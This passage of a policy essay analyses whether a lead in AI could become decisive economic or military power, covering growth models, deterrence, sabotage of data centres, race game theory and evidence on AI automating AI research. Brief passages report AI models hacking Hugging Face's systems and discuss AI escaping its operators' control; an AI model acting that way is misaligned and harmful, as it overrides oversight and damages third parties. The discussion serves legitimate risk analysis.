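But the equations contain no point of no return. Once the head start fades, a policy that would eventually close a twofold gap would also close a fiftyfold one with the same balance of technology, deployment and hardware, though it would take longer. Early action looks better because the gap is still further from 100-fold and because the simulation ends at year 20. In reality, a follower with a fiftieth of the leader's income would struggle to carry out the policy at all. That loss of means is central to Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage,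 but in the simulations the follower's policies stay just as strong however poor it becomes.

It is also unclear how a follower would restrict the leader's access to chips and supply chains. With American export controls on chips, it is the leader that restricts the follower.

A fixed delay behind an accelerating frontier can produce a fivefold income gap, so a follower could not tell from the gap alone whether the lead was self-reinforcing. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a post on the EA Forum, describes poorer countries that adopt transformative AI a fixed number of years late. In its central scenario, the delay leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

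### How the assumptions affect the result

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, so a shortage of people never limits output in the model. Each unit of AI labour does the work of one to 16 people, and a bloc's total labour is the sum of its human and AI labour. The figure of 16 assumes that AI works around the clock, about four times a person's weekly hours, and is four times as efficient.

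In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption that AI and human labour are perfect substitutes and finds that this can either reduce or increase how much additional AI adds to effective labour. If AI supplies nine times as much labour as people, 10% more AI adds about 9% to effective labour under perfect substitution, but about 7.5% if the two are good but imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2. If AI supplies only a tenth as much labour as people, the same increase adds about 0.9% under perfect substitution and 2.4% under imperfect substitution. Sytsma concludes that a decisive economic advantage could still arise, but with different timing.

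The appendix covers only elasticities above one, at which enough AI can make up for any shortage of people. Below one, a shortage of people limits effective labour no matter how much AI a bloc has. With an elasticity of one half, a bloc with unlimited AI would have only twice the effective labour of a bloc whose AI and human labour were equal. This would cap the leader's advantage from deployment, but its technology gap could still grow, since better technology in the model makes people more productive too.

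Even full automation leaves other limits on growth. According to Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note*, machines that can do all the work make a large takeoff possible in principle. Its size would also depend on investment, how fast machines wear out, and whether land, energy or materials run short. Sytsma's model can represent these physical shortages only through hardware capacity.

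The extreme results depend even more on the assumption that feedback stays equally strong at every size of gap. If λx is 0.1, a technology gap grows by at least 10% a year however large it is. But if imitation became more rewarding as the gap widened, so that λx fell by 0.05 for each unit of X, then without the other feedbacks the gap would stop growing at X = 2, where the leader's technology is about seven times as good as the follower's. Sytsma acknowledges that such catch-up would replace endless divergence with a very large but finite gap. The leader could then stay ahead permanently without its advantage ever reaching 100-fold.

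The equations also prevent a follower from overtaking the leader, though it can draw closer. All the head starts favour the same bloc, none of the links between the gaps can turn a lead into a deficit, and there are no chance breakthroughs. The model therefore leaves out one of the main ways leads have ended, both in ordinary markets and in AI.

The model also leaves out third parties. A country outside both blocs might sell the follower chips or join it to share the cost of catching up. It might instead supply the leader or give it a larger market. Trade between the blocs could also help or hinder the follower, which might learn from the leader's exports, as Davidson expected, or come to rely on them and put less effort into developing its own AI, as Sytsma suggests. The model represents all of this with fixed rates of catch-up, so it cannot show how a coalition or a change in trade policy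 would alter those rates over time.

Finally, the model assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, and it measures success only in income. If a leader had 100 times the follower's income and spent a tenth of it on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income on hardware every year. Sytsma leaves open whether that would bring political or military dominance, which would also depend on institutions, deterrence and each side's choices.

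## Whether a capability lead could be turned into control over rivals

A country with 100 times its rival's income could still be unable to make that rival obey. According to an essay in Lawfare, lasting victory in a military AI race would require the leader to conquer its competitor, permanently destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten annihilation so credibly that it submitted permanently. Ending a country's AI research for good would take widespread destruction followed by continual monitoring.

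A leader might be able to do one of these things and still refuse. The writer Gwern gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to bomb Moscow at once. This could in theory have preserved American nuclear supremacy, but the United States was never going to do it. Gwern asks advocates of an AI race which comparable plan they would carry out after winning. A leader unwilling to carry out such a plan could still hold a decisive strategic advantage, and its rivals would then depend on its goodwill.

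### How an AI lead becomes power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power from it. It describes five mechanisms. AGI could raise economic growth and productive capacity, give a state more influence over the world's information, and supply new military capabilities. It could also escape its operators' control on a large scale or have far-reaching political effects, and either could leave the country that built it weaker than before. The first three mechanisms would help a state only if AGI could perform specific valuable tasks more cost-effectively than other options.

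CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. The period in which only the leader has AGI can last no longer than its time lead. CNAS warns that if the arrival of AGI is gradual or hard to observe, the phases could blur, and the leader might miss its opportunity or the follower might not notice the danger.

Andrew Lohn argues in a CSET report that a country could develop and deploy better AI than its rivals and still fail to prevail over them. The AI must first provide a specific competitive advantage. The country then needs a theory of victory, which explains how that advantage leads to success despite the adversary's efforts to prevent it. Lohn examines eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from chess, athletics, finance and other fields, and finds that superior AI can be decisive, substantial,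 negligible or even counterproductive. He expects some decisive cases, but thinks that bottlenecks outside AI and adversaries' countermeasures will limit their number, and that the lead in AI may be too small and brief to provide many.

Lohn sorts theories of victory into six categories, which differ greatly in how much control they would give the leader. Under cooperation, countries share supply chains and rewards, so nobody has to lose. Under denial, a country stops its adversary from achieving its goals, as the United States tries to do with export controls. Denial can protect a lead, but keeping advanced chips from a rival does not give a country control over the rival's laws or borders. Under dominance, the stronger side can enforce its will and the weaker side has little recourse. Lohn considers dominance the main American approach to AI, and it is the category closest to a decisive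 strategic advantage.

RAND researchers made a similar distinction for a war between the United States and China. In a talk summarised in NSI's *U.S. Military Theories of Victory*, they listed dominance, denial, devaluing, brinkmanship and cost-imposition as theories of victory. Dominance leaves the opponent physically unable to continue fighting, while the other four rely on coercing the opponent into deciding to stop. The researchers also said that limiting a war's aims reduces the risk of escalation, which counts against dominance when the opponent has nuclear weapons.

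Converting a capability lead into control over rivals also takes time, during which other countries may learn the same things. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) predicts that private firms and academics will make most AI-driven discoveries with commercial models, and that these discoveries will spread quickly to America's rivals. The article therefore urges Washington to build institutions that can turn a breakthrough into a security capability before rivals do. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre treat integrating AI into national security organisations and integrating it into the economy as separate races from the race to innovate.

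The leader in AI could still fall behind in putting it to military use. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them fastest, has the best operational data and connects them to command systems. The same article describes a Chinese system in which the state can draw civilian AI firms directly into military modernisation. These judgements apply best when both sides have similar models. They would matter less if the leader had AI that could reorganise an army or design a weapon in ways the follower's AI could not, and kept that AI to itself.

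### What each route would require

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out, and then dispute, the argument that a capability lead could be turned into control over rivals. According to that argument, AGI would bring economic and technological superiority, which would then become military superiority. The argument allows for several routes from AGI to military superiority, which need very different amounts of physical work.

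Disabling a rival's command systems would need the least manufacturing. A leader could run many copies of an AI system at once and might find weaknesses in the rival's networks within days. But the rival could disconnect its most important systems, replace damaged equipment or fall back on older ways of giving orders. A disruption of a few days would help only if the leader already had forces in place to exploit it, and preparing those forces could take months or years.

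*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study by Burdette and colleagues (2026), examines the contest between cyberattack and cyberdefence. According to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire, it concludes that AI could make battle networks more resilient in the long term by helping defenders with problems of scale and speed that now favour attackers, although attackers would keep some ability to get in. Even if defenders benefit in the long term, the leader might find weaknesses faster than the follower could repair them during the transition.

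Mass-produced weapons would take longer. If the leader needed a hundredfold increase in its stock of autonomous weapons, the stock would have to double between six and seven times. That would take six to seven years if it doubled every year, or six to seven months if it doubled every month. At the monthly pace, a three-month lead would again give the leader eight times as many weapons as the follower.

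How much those numbers matter depends on the kind of fighting. In the simplest version of Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War, a force's strength equals the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. With eight times as many equally good weapons, the leader would be 64 times as strong as the follower. But a follower with four times as many weapons could match a leader whose weapons were each 16 times as effective. The model assumes that every unit can find and attack the enemy, so it overstates the advantage of numbers if the leader's weapons can strike without being exposed.

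Burdette and colleagues also expect quantity to matter more relative to quality as uncrewed systems become cheaper. This could help a leader with large factories and hurt one that is ahead mainly in software. If China had more manufacturing capacity, an American lead in AI might not produce an American lead in weapons until the AI had also transformed American industry.

An AI system that could persuade foreign officials or voters might achieve its operators' aims without a fight, and it would need no new factories. But it would have to reach those people, and a government can block foreign services or warn its officials about them. The leader would also need to influence the few people who control the rival's armed forces. Shifts in public opinion can take years to change policy, and an authoritarian government may resist them altogether.

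The leader might find it easier to influence countries that have not chosen a side. Anthropic argues that democracies will set the rules and norms for AI if they lead, and that authoritarian governments will set them if Chinese firms catch up or move ahead. Setting the rules would give the leader considerable power, but well short of world domination, because other states could still reject the rules and develop their own systems.

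The force of economic coercion depends on how much a rival would lose if the leader stopped trading with it or withdrew access to its AI. Suppose the leader's AI raises the rival's output by 30%, and the rival's best alternative would raise it by 25%. Losing access would then reduce the rival's output by about 4%, compared with 23% if it had no alternative. A rival whose own AI is only slightly behind therefore has considerable protection, even if everyone prefers the leader's product. The leader could make larger threats if its economy had already outgrown the rest of the world's, but that would take years or extremely fast industrial growth.

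### Nuclear retaliation

A nuclear-armed follower could lose every conventional battle and still inflict more damage than the leader would accept. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe that the United States might ultimately win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major American city to do so. They conclude that AI could give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

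CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States because American nuclear deterrence keeps the country secure. If so, a Chinese or Russian deterrent should offer similar protection against an American AI lead, provided it can survive an attack.

The leader would need extraordinary reliability. Suppose the follower has 200 warheads, and each has the same independent chance of reaching its target:

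| Share of warheads the leader can stop | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 2 | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 2% |

A leader could approach these figures by combining defences. If it destroyed 95% of the warheads before launch and intercepted 95% of the rest, it would stop 99.75%, leaving a 39% chance that at least one got through. Preventing 95% of the remaining launches by disrupting the follower's orders would reduce that chance to about 2.5%. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce this kind of combination: sensors that can find the quietest submarines, small drones that can sabotage nuclear forces, and much better missile defences.

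The calculation favors the leader by assuming that failures are independent. One submarine that escapes detection may carry many warheads, which would all survive. If the follower discovered how the leader's sensors worked, it might defeat them everywhere. A single flaw in the follower's communications, however, might help the leader by preventing all the follower's forces from receiving orders.

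The leader must also be confident in its plan before it acts. If it sees a 10% chance that the whole plan rests on a mistake, it faces a 10% chance of retaliation by almost the follower's entire arsenal, however well the plan would work otherwise. It could test individual sensors and interceptors, but it could not rehearse an attack on the follower's actual forces without risking the war it was preparing for. Simulations by a superintelligent system might reduce the uncertainty, but they would still depend on information about secret forces, and the follower could change its procedures at any time.

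The follower would also use AI to hide. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to improve the search for military targets by combining data from many sensors, but they think armed forces could use sophisticated deception to prevent the searching side from gaining a decisive advantage. If a follower built nine convincing decoys for each missile launcher, the leader would have ten times as many targets to destroy. The leader's AI might learn to distinguish decoys from launchers, so decoys offer lasting protection only if the follower can keep changing them.

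Fearon's argument from countermeasures is strongest when the leader must build and deploy sensors and interceptors over large areas, because the follower would have years to respond. It is weaker if the leader uses a method that needs little new hardware and that the follower has not imagined.

Nuclear weapons also do not protect the follower from every demand. A government can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation if its survival is at stake, but hardly over the loss of an export market or a vote in an international organisation. A leader could therefore press for a long series of concessions, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. The follower might end up much weaker without ever having had a good moment to resist. The leader would have great influence, but would still have to stop short of anything its rival would risk destruction to prevent.

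### What a weaker follower could still do

The follower's AI can be useful in defence without matching the leader's. To gain control, the leader must succeed in several areas at once, whereas the follower needs only one reliable way to impose unacceptable losses. If one unit of the follower's effort could offset ten units of the leader's, the follower could hold out against a leader with up to ten times its capability. If attack were easier than defence, the follower might lose to a leader that was only slightly ahead.

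The relative cost of attack and defense probably differs between areas. RAND assesses that attackers currently have a structural advantage in cyberspace, which suggests that a modest lead could matter there. But hiding a submarine or moving a missile launcher may be much cheaper than finding it. A follower could therefore lose control of many of its computer networks and still keep its deterrent, as long as the orders to use it did not depend on those networks.

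The follower might also steal the leader's models, which could close a software gap within days. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, so American analysts see theft as an option for the United States as well as a threat from China.

Theft would be less effective against other parts of the lead. By the earlier estimates, the United States has roughly five times as much compute as China, so a Chinese government that stole an American model could run about a fifth as many copies if both countries used all their chips for it. It would also lack any factories or weapons the leader had already built. If the leader's AI kept improving quickly, the follower would need to steal again or use the stolen system to continue the research itself. A theft shortly before the leader gained a decisive capability would therefore help the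 follower more than one shortly afterwards.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

A follower that doubts it can defend itself later may try to stop the leader earlier. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang developed this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it mutual assured AI malfunction. Delaney restates it for artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. If a rival were about to develop ASI alone, great powers would fear for their security and survival, so they would attack its AI data centres with cyberweapons or strike the computing and energy infrastructure it needed for training. If every great power expected this response, none would have much to gain from racing ahead.

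Sabotage that only delays the leader's programme could still remove its lead. If the leader is three months ahead and an attack delays it by five, the follower moves two months in front. The original leader would then have the same reason to attack the follower. In principle, the two could keep delaying each other indefinitely, so that neither reaches superintelligence.

It is uncertain how long an attack could delay the leader. Destroying computers does not erase what researchers know, and the leader can store copies of its models elsewhere. If the leading American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, China would need to eliminate fifteen-sixteenths of the American compute to make the two sides equal. Interrupting one very large training run might be easier, because the run could depend on a few sites. A software feedback loop would be harder to interrupt if it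 could use many smaller data centres.

Deterrence also requires each side to know what would provoke an attack. A missile launch is a distinct event, but progress towards superintelligence may consist of many small improvements in systems that also do civilian work. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller argue that seeing AI as a winner-takes-all race is itself dangerous. They think the competition leaves many opportunities for misunderstanding and makes countries' behaviour unpredictable because it depends on expectations about the future. A government might attack because it believed its rival was close to superintelligence, even if the rival's project was about to fail.

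CNAS recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI, set performance thresholds for frontier systems, and run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China. Governments would need to settle such questions well in advance for the threat of sabotage to be predictable.

A Lowy Institute commentary is more pessimistic about deterrence. It argues that two states will race even when both know the technology is unsafe, because they share the risk of extinction while only the winner gains supremacy. Fear of an accident might therefore not restrain a government that expects its rival to race anyway, since holding back would remove only part of the danger and leave it behind. Sabotage, the form of prevention that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, could still physically stop a project whose owners were willing to accept any risk. But a peaceful outcome would be less likely,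 because a state that ignores the danger of extinction may also ignore threats against its data centres.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence also count against it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are rational, understand the technology's importance and put their own survival first. Such a state would want to build superintelligence before its rival, but the rival, reasoning the same way, would see the project as a threat to its survival.

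The rival might then risk a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that an attack on the United States could provoke nuclear retaliation. The rival might still prefer that risk to the certainty of permanently losing its security, especially if it thought it could keep the war limited. It would have to act before the leader finished, because afterward it could no longer deter the leader.

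They add two dangers that a leader would face even if nobody attacked it. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people directing it would gain extraordinary power over their own country. A fast, secret race would leave little room for democratic checks, so the winning state could lose its existing form of government.

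These dangers change the two states' incentives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. Racing is then better whatever the other side does. Suppose instead that the risk of war and loss of control lowers the payoff for racing alone to 2, and for racing together to 1. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 3p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better whenever p is more than one half.

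Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) opposes the idea, arguing that China accepts the benefits of international agreements while evading their obligations. With the payoffs above, an American government that gave China less than an even chance of holding back would still race, so the two sides can disagree about whether to join a race even if they agree that it would be dangerous.

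Aschenbrenner accepts much the same premises but draws the opposite conclusion. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he calls an international safety treaty fanciful, because governments that took AGI seriously enough to worry about its dangers would also see that military and economic predominance was at stake. The dispute therefore depends on whether governments could verify restraint. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the wider economy. This argument is less convincing if the leading project grows out of a commercial laboratory that also serves its customers from the same data centres.

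The argument also depends on what rivals believe. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community does not treat it as the central goal the way Silicon Valley does. A Global Times commentary from October 2026 accuses Washington of seeking security through unchallengeable superiority, and predicts that China will respond to pressure by strengthening its own innovation and defences. This is some evidence that Chinese observers worry about American dominance, but one newspaper commentary cannot show that China's leaders would attack to prevent it.

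### If the lead is secret or very fast

Katzke and Futerman accept that a state could race without a significant risk of war if its adversaries did not understand what superintelligence would mean, if it kept its project secret, or if its adversaries thought they could win the race. They consider secrecy unlikely because of the project's size. A rival could hardly miss the construction of enormous data centres or the purchase of huge numbers of chips.

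The rival might still not know what those chips were doing. American companies already keep some of their best models internal for months, and a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief says that outsiders have limited visibility into unreleased Chinese models. A leader could therefore hide how close it was to a decisive capability even if rivals knew it had an AI programme. This partial secrecy is much easier than the total secrecy that Katzke and Futerman reject, and it might be enough to prevent a well-timed attack.

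Secrecy would not make the leader safe. A rival that could not tell whether a large data centre was running a chatbot or automating AI research might assume the worst and strike earlier. Secrecy therefore makes the rival less likely to act at the right moment, but more likely to act on a false alarm. Spies or departing employees could also reveal the project just as it became most threatening.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, since rivals could otherwise keep up or interfere. But a leap that fast would leave a rival too little time to attack, even as it gave the rival a reason to. A rival that needed two months to detect the change, agree on a response and prepare an attack could stop a takeoff that gave six months' warning, but not one that gave three weeks'.

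A rational rival could anticipate this and attack before the takeoff began. The Manhattan Trap therefore still applies to a very fast lead if the rival is convinced in advance that the lead would be decisive. It fails if the rival waits for clear evidence, as many governments probably would rather than start a war over a forecast. It could also fail if the rival kept racing because public rankings made the race look close, unaware that the leader's unreleased systems had moved much further ahead.

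Agreements not to race become harder to enforce for the same reason. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret until AGI arrives. As AGI appears closer, the threat of punishment deters less because less time remains to punish cheating. Suppose cheating is worth 10 units, detection is immediate but only 50% likely, and a state that is caught loses 2 units in each remaining month. The expected penalty is 24 units with 24 months left, which exceeds the gain from cheating, but only 6 units with six months left, which does not.

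RAND finds that fear of a shared catastrophe can discourage some cheating. A state that cheats to reach AGI first is harder to discourage, and shortly before AGI arrives, the only effective penalties may be those that would still apply afterwards. Rivals would have to arrange these penalties in advance, and a leader that expected to dominate its rivals after reaching AGI might not take the penalties seriously.

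Secrecy and speed would help a leader most if it could gain control through software alone. If it also needed to build large numbers of weapons or spread sensors across the oceans, its rivals could see much of that work and would have time to respond, even if the AI advance had taken only a few weeks.

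## Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

An AI advance that took only a few weeks would probably require AI systems to do most of the research. Anthropic calculates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). This figure measures AI's share of the work, but the case for a decisive lead depends on how much faster the work gets done.

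### Why AI can do more of the work without speeding up progress

Three measures are easy to confuse: the share of work that AI does, the speed-up on a single task, and the speed-up of overall progress. The first two can rise a long way while the third hardly moves. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 for writing code, 10 for reviewing it, 30 for waiting on experiments and 10 for deciding what to try:

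| What AI does | Days the project takes | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code ten times faster | 55 | 1.8 times |
| Writes code instantly | 50 | 2 times |
| Writes, reviews and decides ten times faster | 37 | 2.7 times |

In the second row, AI writes all the code and coding takes no time, yet the project is only twice as fast because the other steps take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has run into a textbook case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now generates so much code that human review has become the constraint.

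Faster projects also speed up only part of AI progress, because some of it comes from larger training runs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates that the computing used in frontier training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Together, these are equivalent to a 13.5-fold yearly increase in computing. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and nothing else changed, the yearly increase would be about 40-fold, which is 42% more doublings per year.

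### What Anthropic has measured

The 26% figure comes from the R&D Automation Index, which the company introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, but none was at AL5.

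According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by taking about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and that companies lack a standard method.

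The cut-off at AL4 may make the change look more abrupt than it was. A task counts only once Claude needs little enough direction, with no partial credit for coming close. If many tasks fell just short in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved a large share of the work past the cut-off.

AI also does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026, which greatly reduced one class of software errors. The supervising engineer thought a person would have needed four years to do this. But nobody would have spent those four years, so the fixes did not bring Anthropic's next model four years closer.

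The most striking result on a single task comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The test fixes the goal and the scoring, so it doesn't measure how well a model chooses what to work on. A 52-fold gain also would not carry over to code that engineers had already made efficient, because a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

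Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but it does not show that Claude's judgement is better than the researchers', since Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had done badly.

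In a more open-ended trial, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, with computing that cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

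Outsiders have mainly had to rely on what staff say to judge how much AI speeds up research as a whole. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The code each engineer merges per day has also risen eightfold compared with 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, objected to similar survey evidence because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. But METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. The absence of any work at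 AL5 is therefore not much reassurance.

METR later got much closer access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but found much of it open to several plausible interpretations. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of that evidence.

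OpenAI publishes less comparable figures. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so the figure shows that OpenAI's way of working changed rapidly, but not how large the share has become or how much research that computing produces. Automation can also rise while development slows for other reasons. In its September update on automating research, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training after its models hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

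### Whether models are improving faster

If AI were greatly accelerating research, new models should eventually improve faster. Anthropic points out that the length of task AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. The faster rise of Epoch AI's capabilities index since September 2024 is the same sign of acceleration, because by Epoch's rule of thumb, the index's 14 points a year amount to a doubling in task length every 4.3 months.

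Progress has therefore sped up, but AI may not be the cause. The faster pace on Epoch's index began with the first reasoning models, which came out about five months before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Between February and August 2026, the share of work at Anthropic led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter. If that had sharply accelerated the whole field, the index should have started climbing even faster, but a single rate describes the whole period well. Some of the effect may not have appeared yet, since a model released in August reflects months of earlier research.

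AI's contribution could also be growing while the pace of progress stays steady, because further improvements tend to take more effort. But companies have been increasing their other inputs too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates suggesting that staff numbers at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Steady progress is therefore compatible with AI contributing very little, or with AI making up for the increasing difficulty of research.

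### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to separate these possibilities. They ask whether AI's contribution would be enough to keep progress accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

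The return to research, r in the software feedback loop, is estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both appear to have tripled each year, so r is about one. On Epoch's index, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. The product of r, this gain, and the effect of each point on research effort therefore exceeds one only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

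Nobody has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code. Studies from that time had not shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. If the gain rose over those 16 points from nothing to the fourfold figure Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised research effort by about 9%, which is below the threshold.

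On these figures, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency produces a model that raises research effort by about 48%. If r is one, research effort must double for the next doubling to arrive as quickly as the last. AI therefore supplies roughly half of the increase needed, and people and chips have to supply the rest.

The result is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Studies that Cunningham and colleagues review put the yearly gain in efficiency anywhere from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. If research effort still triples each year, the published estimates imply:

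| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Research effort each index point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (first stage of training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, frontier models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (first stage of training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% per point would already be enough for acceleration to sustain itself. But 9% is probably too high, because it treats a gain in staff output as an equal gain in research effort, and research also needs computing for experiments. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, which is too little in every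 row. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers estimated their own gains at only 1.4- to twofold, which would lower the figure further.

The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have contributed far more than the first. If the gain rose from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those added more than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Forecasters gave such acceleration modest odds before most of this evidence appeared. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave an 8% chance.

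*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason why a small effect today might not stay small. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. If AI supplies 1% of all research effort and its contribution grows tenfold a year, total effort rises by 9% in the first year, by 83% in the second, and more than fivefold in the third. This example assumes that AI's work can fully replace people's, but bottlenecks might prevent that.

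### Whether compute limits the loop

Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of released models, and later studies found similar proportions at Chinese companies. A shortage of computing for experiments could therefore slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Suppose each accounts for half of research effort, and AI multiplies the thinking tenfold while the supply of chips stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one, research effort rises 3.2-fold. If it is one half, meaning that one is harder to substitute for the other, research effort rises only 1.8-fold and can never more than double, however much thinking AI adds. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors,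 tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing, which would answer the question but be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

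The size of training runs may be a second limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals the size of the training run multiplied by either algorithmic quality or the size of the run, whichever is smaller. If quality and size are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling quality alone leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. In that case, a company that automated its research could greatly improve its algorithms and still have to wait for more chips before it benefited.

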